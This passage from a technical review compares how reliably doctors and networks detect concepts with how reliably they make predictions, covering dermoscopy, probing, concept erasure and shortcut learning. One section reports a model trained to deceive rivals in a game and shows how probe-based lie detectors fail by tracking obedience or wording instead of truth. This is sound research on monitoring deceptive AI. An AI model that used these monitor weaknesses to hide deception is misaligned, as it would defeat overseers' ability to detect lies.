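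These figures are probably higher than they would be in a clinic, because experts had chosen the images as clear examples of particular features. The study also recruited a crowd through a smartphone game. Only two of the 190 users who gave their occupation were dermatologists, though many were medical students. Users completed a tutorial, and Kentley and colleagues excluded those who did badly on test items. The crowd's median kappa was then 0.80 for vessels and 0.58 for network structures. People with little experience of diagnosing melanoma can therefore recognize some of the features without inferring them from the diagnosis.

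Merging features removes some of the information that doctors use. A pigment network is common in harmless moles, but an atypical one is a sign of melanoma. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines an atypical network partly by "increased variability in the color, thickness, and spacing" of its lines, so each observer must decide how much variability is too much. Carrera and colleagues found an ICC of 0.39 for the absence of a network but 0.21 for an atypical one. The 2003 figures don't show this difference, with 0.44 for the pigment network overall and 0.45 for an atypical network.

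### Machine detection of criteria and disease

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a competition in 2018 with separate tasks for finding visual criteria in skin images and diagnosing disease. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best entry for criteria had an average Jaccard index of 0.473. The best entry for diagnosis had a balanced accuracy of 0.885 over seven diseases and an AUC of 0.949 for melanoma.

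The balanced accuracy of 0.885 and the Jaccard index of 0.473 can't be meaningfully subtracted, because balanced accuracy doesn't require locating anything. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, measures how well the marked areas overlap, so a detector that finds every streak but draws its outline too wide gets a low score. Even when three experts traced the outlines of whole lesions, a much simpler task, their average overlap was only 0.786.

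The criteria also had fewer training images than diagnosis did, 2,594 compared with 10,015. A single clinician labelled the criteria, which Kentley and colleagues consider a likely reason for the low scores.

The previous year's competition used AUC for both tasks, and its results do not show the gap. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (Codella, Gutman et al., 2017) reports a best average AUC of 0.895 for four features, including 0.945 for pigment network and 0.960 for streaks, and a best AUC of 0.874 for melanoma among individual entries. However, the feature detectors classified small patches, while the diagnostic models classified whole images. Patches of plain skin are easy to reject, which can raise the AUC for features. The feature result is also weak evidence of what was achievable, because only two teams entered that task.

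### Concept-based melanoma classifiers

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison. It used Derm7pt, a set of images with expert labels for the seven criteria of the 7-point checklist. Two networks trained to detect the criteria had mean AUCs of 0.822 and 0.849, and a network trained to detect melanoma had an AUC of 0.833, so on average the criteria were about as easy to detect as melanoma.

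These averages count a pigment network as present whether it is typical or atypical, although that distinction is the one that matters most for diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues tested the better of the two concept detectors on 200 images from another centre. It had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92 for streaks, regression and blue-white veil, but only 0.58 for telling atypical networks from typical ones. Some of the difficulty may come from the other centre's labelling or from the low resolution (128 by 128 pixels), which could blur the network's fine lines. Still, the detector did worst on a criterion that requires a graded judgement that people also find difficult.

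The criteria don't fully determine the diagnosis either. In Derm7pt, 30.3% of images have the same combination of seven criteria as an image with a different diagnosis. A model that diagnoses those images correctly must use other information, such as how pronounced a feature is.

Rahman and colleagues also tested explanation methods on classifiers whose correct explanation they knew. They trained one classifier to separate images with high and low scores for blue-white veil. Real veils were so rare that the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in their veil scores, compared with 1.22 for vascular structures and −1.12 for pigment network. TCAV still ranked the veil as the most important concept, but this success was circular because the example images that defined the concept were chosen using the same scores as the classifier's training labels.

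To avoid the problem, they paired images that differed strongly in one criterion and hardly at all in the other six. TCAV identified the right criterion for 11 of the 16 classifiers trained on such pairs. An image generator that could raise or lower each criterion identified the right one for all 16.

They then applied the generator to six ordinary melanoma classifiers. Raising the pigmentation setting from its lowest to its highest value multiplied the odds the classifiers gave to melanoma by about 16 on average. Doing the same with the pigment network setting left the odds almost unchanged. In the 2003 study, an atypical network had the strongest association with melanoma of the seven checklist criteria. An explanation that cited the network would therefore sound convincing to a dermatologist, but this test doesn't support it.

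However, the generator's settings are imprecise. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the measured blue-white veil even more than the measured pigmentation, and no expert checked whether the generated pigment networks looked atypical. The test therefore can't rule out that the classifiers respond to atypical pigment networks in real images.

Some newer concept-based classifiers give plainly circular explanations. De Santis and colleagues show a version of VLG-CBM that classified a lesion as melanoma with "cancer" as its most influential concept, followed by redness. Since melanoma is a cancer, the first concept mostly repeats the diagnosis. *DermoGPT* (2026) treats the description of a lesion, the reasoning and the diagnosis as separate tasks, and scores their consistency. The consistency score can expose contradictions, but a model that inferred the description from the diagnosis would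 also be consistent.

### Does the diagnosis come before the criteria?

The 2003 study suggested that observers rely on an overall impression of the lesion, independently of individual criteria. Carrera and colleagues went further, saying that observers may diagnose first and then look for criteria that fit, much as people can recognize a scene before the objects in it. The accuracy figures from 2003 are compatible with this. Pattern analysis had a specificity of 83.4%, about 12 to 13 percentage points higher than the methods with fixed rules, at a similar sensitivity, so experts evidently use information that the rules leave out.

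Carrera and colleagues did not ask participants for a diagnosis, to reduce its influence on how they judged the criteria. Agreement on the criteria was still low, which suggests that fitting criteria to a stated diagnosis isn't the main cause of disagreement. But the researchers acknowledge that participants could have formed a diagnosis without stating it. Agreement on atypical networks and regression was much lower than in 2003. A shared diagnosis may have made the earlier observers' answers more alike, or the later participants may have been less experienced and the lesions harder to judge.

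The other main explanation is vague definitions, and the 2003 study offers some evidence for it. When observers assessed 20 of the lesions again, they agreed with themselves much better than with each other. For irregular streaks, kappa was 0.61 within observers and 0.32 between them. We would expect this if each doctor applied a fairly stable personal standard. It doesn't rule out an overall impression as the explanation, because that could be stable too.

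A gap can also arise when doctors do assess the criteria first. Suppose seven criteria each have an agreement of 0.34, like the average for the 7-point checklist, and observers make independent mistakes on them. If the criteria tend to occur in the same lesions, adding them up cancels some of the mistakes. With r for the agreement on one criterion, k for the number of criteria and c for the correlation between the true criteria, the agreement on the total is

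r(1 + (k − 1)c) / [r(1 + (k − 1)c) + 1 − r]

With c = 0.5, this gives 0.67. Converting the total to a yes or no at its midpoint lowers kappa to about 0.47, the same as the observed agreement on the checklist diagnosis. The value of c is an assumption, and real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. But the example shows that a gap of this size can arise without the diagnosis coming first.

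An experiment could separate these explanations by showing doctors the same lesion with different suggested diagnoses. If the suggestion changed which criteria they reported, their reports would depend at least partly on the diagnosis. None of the agreement studies above did this.

### What criteria are good for if they come second

A criterion that a doctor names after making a diagnosis can still be evidence for it, even if it didn't lead the doctor to that diagnosis. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 22,796 lesions in which shiny white structures and pseudopods, a type of streak with a bulbous end, were highly specific for melanoma. A colleague can look for such a feature and dispute whether it is present, although the check is more independent if the colleague doesn't know the first doctor's diagnosis.

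Criteria can also help with teaching. Pham and colleagues describe a test of a checklist for lesions on the palms and soles, with 175 readers and 677 lesions. The checklist had a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 65.0%, but it did no better than unaided pattern recognition. They still consider it useful for teaching and for making assessments more consistent. A beginner can practise looking for a named structure, but can't learn much from hearing that a lesion looks wrong to an expert.

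Doctors cannot justify the diagnosis of some melanomas by the usual visual criteria. Pham and colleagues cite a study of melanomas that doctors found by repeatedly photographing suspicious moles. In 59.2% of these cases, the features that the criteria describe had not yet developed, and doctors recognized the melanoma only by comparing the new image with an earlier one.

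## Text classifiers and probes that detect the wrong concept

In the cases so far, networks or doctors detected a concept less reliably than the prediction it was supposed to explain. A probe can instead indicate a concept with high confidence because it has detected the prediction itself, or something correlated with it. The detection gap then looks small even if the network doesn't represent the concept at all.

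### High probe accuracy without the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied this error in text classifiers. One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "nobody" or "never", so the concept "negation" goes together with the class "contradiction". By changing the mix of examples, they could set the strength of this link, which they call κ:

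κ = (examples in which concept and class agree) / (all examples)

At κ = 0.5 the concept doesn't help to predict the class, and at κ = 1 each determines the other.

They first trained a classifier only on examples without negation words, so that learning to detect negation would not help it classify them. They then trained probes to detect negation in its representation. Probe accuracy was about 50% at κ = 0.5 and rose with κ, although only the mix of examples had changed. In another setting, where the representation did contain the concept, accuracy started at about 94.5% and still rose with κ.

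The 50% is surprisingly low because the classifier was built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that has surely learned something about negation. In their removal experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained each RoBERTa probe for only one pass through the data. If they did the same here, the probes may have missed a concept that was present. Even then, the rise with κ would show that the probes used the class.

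Suppose 1,000 examples have κ = 0.9:

| | Negation | No negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 450 | 50 |
| No contradiction | 50 | 450 |

A probe that receives only the class and outputs "negation" for every contradiction is right in 900 cases. If it gets the class from a network that recognizes contradictions with 95% accuracy, it is still right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The detection gap would be only 9 percentage points, even though the probe has no information about negation except what the class implies.

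If the data is balanced, with 250 examples of each combination of class and negation, the class-only probe is right in 500 of 1,000 cases, no better than guessing. A probe that recognizes negation words with 90% accuracy in every combination would still be 90% accurate. Testing an existing probe on balanced data shows whether it depends on the class, and training a new one on such data shows whether the representation contains the concept in a form the probe can use. Both checks work only if someone has already thought of the correlated property and labelled it.

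Kumar and colleagues turn this into a spuriousness score, using only the minority examples, in which concept and class disagree:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

A is the probe's accuracy on the minority examples. A* is the accuracy of a clean probe, trained on examples from a single class so that it can't use the class to detect the concept. If the clean probe gets 90% of the minority examples right and the ordinary probe gets 36%, the ordinary probe's score, ψ, is 0.6. The class-only probe gets every minority example wrong, so its score is 1. In all the settings tested, the probes' scores rose with κ. Swapping concept and class in the definition gives a score for how much a classifier depends on the concept.

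### Why the probe uses the class when the concept would be enough

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use the class even when the concept's own features allow 100% accuracy, so this is not limited to concepts that are hard to detect.

Suppose the representation of each text consists of two numbers, a concept feature c and a task feature t. In 90% of texts the two have the same sign, and (c, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). In the rest they have opposite signs, and (c, t) is (3, −1) or (−3, 1). The concept is present whenever c is positive, so a probe that uses only c makes no mistakes. Its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest text, is 1.

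Tilting the boundary so that the probe's score is (c + t)/√2 puts all four kinds of text on the correct side, 2/√2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Training that maximizes the margin will therefore produce the tilted probe, which gives the task feature as much weight as the concept.

The general proof has the same structure. It assumes the representation keeps concept and task features separate, and that the task feature points the right way for the texts nearest the clean boundary. Tilting the boundary slightly then moves it away from those texts, and the other texts are too far away to limit the margin. The clean probe therefore can't have the largest margin, so training won't produce it.

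Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it can separate the training data perfectly and trains for long enough. Perfect separation is common in practice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their probes perfectly separated the training pictures for all 148 concepts, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were pictures. Strong regularization or early stopping can lead to a different solution, so the theorem doesn't cover every probe.

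### What selectivity and description length can rule out

One common way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation is to measure its selectivity, which is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe had to memorize each word's tag.

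A linear probe identified 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network could memorize random tags almost as well.

However, the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation contributes nothing to the control task. The control task assigns random tags according to the word, and a word's identity is easier to recover from some representations than from others.

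Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits one person needs to send the labels to another who already has the representations. In one version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, and continue with ever more data. The total length is

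L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + …]

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K the number of possible labels. The probability pᵢ is the one that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block. If the probe learns the labels from few examples, L is short.

On ELMo's first layer, their probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, but describing the real tags took 96 kilobits and describing the random ones took 515. The probe needed much more data to learn the random tags, which accuracy alone hardly shows. The results were also stable across ten probe designs, whereas selectivity depends heavily on the design.

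Neither selectivity nor description length would catch the class-only probe in the negation example. The probe has 90% accuracy on the real labels and would have about 50% on labels assigned to each text at random, so its selectivity is 40 points. If it gives its answers a probability of 0.9, the 1,000 labels take about 469 bits instead of 1,000, plus the bits needed to learn the rule, which are fewer when the class is easier to detect. The two measures can rule out memorization and needlessly complicated probes, but not probes that detect a simple correlated property.

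A control task is more informative if its labels preserve the correlation that the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on hidden states from different positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Success was more common at earlier positions, so a probe could have done well by recognizing the position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was still higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

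The same idea works for negation. Shuffling the negation labels separately within contradictions and non-contradictions still leaves 90% of contradictions labeled "negation". The class-only probe does equally well on real and shuffled labels, so its selectivity falls to zero.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Even if a probe detects the right concept, the network may not use that concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe on one of the networks still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on pairs with mixed tenses.

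Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, in networks of the same design trained on the full data, probe accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. A network can therefore retain information about a property from earlier training without needing it for its current task.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a causal test in which they erase a property from the representation and measure how much the model's performance falls. They erase it with iterative null-space projection (INLP). They train a linear probe to predict the property, remove the direction the probe uses, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes do no better than always guessing the most common answer.

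In tests of six grammatical properties in the language model BERT, a probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this property barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with the effect of erasure.

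Any large change to a representation can hurt performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes the directions between the average representations of different labels. LEACE removes all linear information about the property while changing the representation as little as possible. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% without erasure.

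| Erased property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Grammatical relations | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Grammatical relations | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
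| Detailed parts of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Broad parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Broad parts of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results are not evidence that BERT uses those two. INLP had removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation. The methods that remove less suggest that BERT uses all three properties, but the estimated effect depends strongly on the method. Erasing grammatical relations causes a drop of 85 percentage points with INLP and only 7 with LEACE.

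### How erasing a concept can damage the task

Amnesic probing assumes that the erased directions belong to the concept, which isn't true of the tilted probe from the earlier example. Removing that probe's direction changes the task feature from t to (t − c)/2. The feature becomes zero for the texts at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which make up 90% of the data, so a classifier that uses only t can no longer tell them apart.

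The erasure can also make a classifier depend on a concept it used to ignore. Suppose two more texts have the same task feature, t = 1, but concept features of 3 and −3. After the erasure, their task features are −1 and 2, so the classifier puts them in different classes. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in such a representation.

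The test used classifiers trained so that they could not use the concept, so correct erasure should have left their performance unchanged. For contradictions, INLP reduced accuracy to chance at every κ above 0.5. In two tasks using Twitter posts, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifiers used the concepts.

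Stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, classifiers had to find number words in texts whose length was correlated with the answer. At κ = 0.8, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing a text's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, which was more than it did before the erasure.

Elazar and colleagues' two controls probably wouldn't catch this error. The first compares the erasure with the removal of random directions. Removing random directions usually hurts performance less than removing the task feature, so the concept would seem to matter. The second gives the model the true concept labels after the erasure and checks whether performance recovers. At κ = 0.9, those labels alone predict the class with 90% accuracy, so performance would largely recover even if the erasure had removed the task feature.

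The gentler methods have the same weakness when concept and class are correlated. In the two-number example, texts with the concept average (1.2, 0.8), and texts without it average (−1.2, −0.8). Mean projection and LEACE would both erase the direction between these averages, which includes part of the task feature.

Another approach is adversarial training, which changes the representation until a probe can no longer detect the concept. On the contradiction task, it reduced the classifiers' dependence on negation but didn't eliminate it. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about κ. Kumar and colleagues point out that a representation without the concept would give the same result, because the probe could still predict the concept from the class, so an accuracy of κ can't show whether the concept is gone.

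Later erasure methods try to preserve the information the task needs. SPLICE, introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), removes all linear information about the concept while keeping the representation's covariance with the class unchanged. This is possible only if the directions associated with the concept and the class don't coincide. Holstege and colleagues also prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to the same predictions from a new linear classifier trained without regularization, so SPLICE's advantage over LEACE is mainly for classifiers that aren't retrained.

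SPLICE may be less suitable for testing whether a model uses a concept. If a fixed linear classifier follows the erased layer, the covariance between its scores and the true class stays unchanged, so accuracy might fall little even when the model depends on the concept. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) also starts from the problem that removing a concept can damage others correlated with it, but limits erasure to changes that keep a representation similar to those of natural inputs.

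### Probes of large language models

Developers would like to use probes to monitor large language models for lies or harmful requests, but a probe may detect a correlated property instead, often just the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict three aspects of what a user's request requires. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three right for 94% of ordinary requests but only 60% of requests with misleading wording. A classifier that only counted words fell from 83% to 39%, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary, but their score on ordinary requests greatly overstated how well they would do when the wording was misleading.

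*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, though, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on data from a different source.

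Some researchers now routinely check for such effects. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels and with classifiers given only short character sequences from the text. The text-only comparison measures how well the wording alone predicts the label, but it can't detect a correlation between the label and something the model computes, such as its intended answer.

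Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined a case where that kind of correlation is perfect. In a simple game, a language model is supposed to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the answer the model should give always matches the true bit, so κ = 1. A probe trained only on those prompts could have learned to detect either one, and testing it on similar prompts cannot show which.

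One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned to deceive every rival, so its answers to rivals always differed from the truth. A truth probe trained on ally prompts had an AUC of 0.006 on rival prompts, which means it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. The truth was still recoverable from the same activations, because a probe trained on both kinds of prompt reached an AUC of 1.000. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a copy of the prompt's content, since the prompt stated the secret bit.

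Similar correlations affect probes proposed as lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests such probes on examples that reverse correlations common in training data. For example, honest answers usually follow the user's instructions, so a probe may detect obedience instead of truth. One test compares two answers to a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets: "(13)", which is true but disobeys the request, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it.

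On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUC below 0.4 on this test, so they tended to rate the obedient falsehoods as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards in other tests. A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" scored only 0.141. It had reached 0.901 on answers from role-played characters such as conspiracy theorists, where every false answer followed a role-play instruction and every true one followed an ordinary instruction. When true and false answers both followed the role-play instruction, its AUC fell to 0.328.

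Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to give wrong answers, so that obedience was no longer correlated with truth. It scored 1.000 on the three tests with reversed correlations, as expected from its training. It also scored 0.976 on the role-play test with identical instructions, which was not part of its training. However, on Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed-correlation tests but had an AUC of only 0.171 on the role-play test, so at least one further correlation probably remains unidentified.

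## Synthetic data in which the ease of each feature is set by hand

Ramaswamy and colleagues claim that explanatory concepts must be easier to learn than the class they explain. This would be more convincing if networks generally neglected features that are hard to extract. Photographs are poorly suited to testing this, because nobody knows exactly how hard a bed is to detect or how strongly it indicates a bedroom. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data in which they set both quantities.

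### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Predictivity is how often a feature, used alone, gives the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Hermann and colleagues gave every example two features, a "core" feature with higher predictivity and a "shortcut" feature with higher availability. In animal photographs, the animal is typically the core feature and the background is the shortcut.

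Each example has a class y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +μ when y is +1 and −μ when y is −1. The sign of a number is the best guess at the class from that number alone, and the feature's predictivity is how often this guess is right. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%.

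The network never receives the hidden numbers. Its input is a list of 100 values,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how often it matches the class. In other runs, Hermann and colleagues made the core feature harder to extract by passing it through several layers of a random network, which preserves the information but scrambles it.

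Some use of the shortcut can be justified, since two features together may predict the class better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier, which they found by linear discriminant analysis, with a correlation of 0.6 between the features within each class. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. It is right 90.7% of the time, only 0.7 percentage points more than with the core feature alone.

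To see which feature a network uses, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, including many in which the two features point to different classes. With ŷ for the network's answer (0 or 1) and n for the number of combinations,

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

A classifier's reliance on the shortcut is 1 if it uses only the shortcut, −1 if it uses only the core feature, and 0 if it uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

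### Networks lean towards the available feature

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one, the shortcut. With enough amplification, they could do so even when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce it. Scrambling the core feature also produced a bias.

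A positive bias doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. When the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67. At those settings, a network with a bias of 0.53, which Hermann and colleagues report for one example, would still rely slightly more on the core feature.

Another version of the test used pictures of a circle and a square, in which the circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the core feature. When both colours were equally predictive, an 18-layer image network became more biased towards the circle's colour as the circle grew. When the circle was four times its original size, the bias persisted even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. A feature's size in the picture is therefore one source of its availability.

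Tests on photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds. The bird matched the label in 99% of the pictures, and they varied how often the background matched the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Smiling had a similar effect on networks trained to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive.

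This comparison shows only that predictivity doesn't explain the networks' behaviour. Stronger evidence is that enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey each made the networks rely more on the bird. Such changes also affected a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet when only its last layer was trained on the birds, though pretraining weakened the effect.

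### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. The kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. In a very wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so the outcome can be calculated.

The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ, and the error in that pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

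For the two-feature data, a linear network has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, has two. Suppose we now make one feature slightly more available. With a single pattern, the learned function can change in size but not in shape. With two patterns, their mixture can change, and Hermann and colleagues use the change in shape as their measure of how sensitive the network is to that feature. For the ReLU network, the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

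a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's availability and μ increases with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ. A shortcut with 85% predictivity overtakes a core feature with 90% once it is 1.24 times as available, while a shortcut with 60% would have to be about 5 times as available.

The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size, since the difference first appears in the ninth derivative. The derivation assumes two layers and tightly clustered classes, and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation. Linear networks are unbiased only by this measure of sensitivity. In the same theory, a linear network multiplies each hidden number by a²μ in its output, so the more available feature still gets more weight.

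Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of tight clusters and show that linear networks can also favour shortcuts, if some groups in the data are larger than others. A typical biased dataset has many waterbirds over water and few over land. When the centres of the groups lie in perpendicular directions, the weight of group k in the trained network's output has the size

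w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (v + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the group's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ the distance of its centre from zero, and v the average variance within groups. With all distances equal to 1 and v = 0.5, a group with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the imbalance almost disappears.

Larger groups also have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. But the final weights are the best linear fit to the training data. They reflect how common each group is and don't show that the network neglects a difficult feature.

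### Availability depends on the label and on earlier training

Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in real networks. They calculate the kernel matrix K for 500 training pictures and measure how well a set of labels g aligns with its largest eigenvalues:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

On the bird and face photographs, labels based partly on the shortcut scored only about 0.02 higher than the true labels, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 higher on handwritten digits whose colour was the shortcut. For the photographs, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at which groups the network misclassified, which partly explains why those labels closely match the network's predictions.

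Availability rose when Hermann and colleagues increased the correlation between the shortcut and the true label, probably because training adapts the kernel to the label and so makes anything correlated with the label easier to extract. In a trained bedroom classifier, a concept such as "bed" might then be easy to extract because beds are found in bedrooms, whether or not the network uses them to recognize bedrooms. Hermann and colleagues could separate availability from predictivity because they defined availability by how they built the input. Availability measured in a trained network is harder to separate from predictivity.

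The measure can also miss a shortcut. In one experiment with smaller birds, the background label had lower availability than the true label, yet the network's final predictions matched the background label better. The network had first learned to call every bird a land bird, the more common answer. This raised the availability of the true label, which was closer to that answer than the background label was.

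### Relative extractability in language models

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, had earlier asked a similar question about text. In their data, a target feature t always determines the label, while a spurious feature s often accompanies it. The only evidence against s comes from counterexamples, which contain s without t. They measured how hard each feature is to extract with Voita and Titov's description length (MDL), which is shorter for easier features, and defined

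relative extractability of t = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

Unlike an ordinary probe, the classifier they used for this measurement could adjust all of the network's layers.

They first trained small networks on sequences of ten numbers, using the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, which took about 0.3 kilobits to describe, the network learned to ignore the 2 even when counterexamples made up only 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, which took 398 kilobits, the network kept making mistakes even with a large share of counterexamples.

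They then trained language models on 20 datasets to recognize grammatical sentences. In one, the target was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". The easier the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples a model needed for nearly perfect performance. The rank correlation between these two quantities was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when tested on it alone, so a model may ignore a feature that it is able to learn.

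Part of the correlation is expected, because in the grammar experiments Lovering and colleagues measured the target's difficulty by training a classifier to separate counterexamples from sentences with both features, a distinction the models also had to learn in the main task. They note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained with rewards.

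### Hard features that networks use

Networks do not always rely on the easier feature. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built features from parity, which is whether the number of ones in a hidden selection of bits is odd or even. Parity is hard to learn because no single bit gives any hint of the answer, and it gets harder as the string grows.

In one experiment, models were trained on data with two features. One had 8 bits and 85% predictivity, while the other varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% predictivity. With at least 80,000 training examples, both a simple layered network and a transformer (the design behind most language models) learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, even when it was a perfectly predictive 12-bit feature, which is considerably harder than the 8-bit one.

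A second experiment combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, and one hard feature that was always right. If the easy features err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, so using the hard feature could have improved accuracy a lot. With 8,000 examples, both networks failed to use a hard feature of 10 or more bits unless the easy features were only 2 bits long. They fitted the training data almost perfectly but had too few examples to learn the hard feature. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the simple network, but the transformer often did worse.

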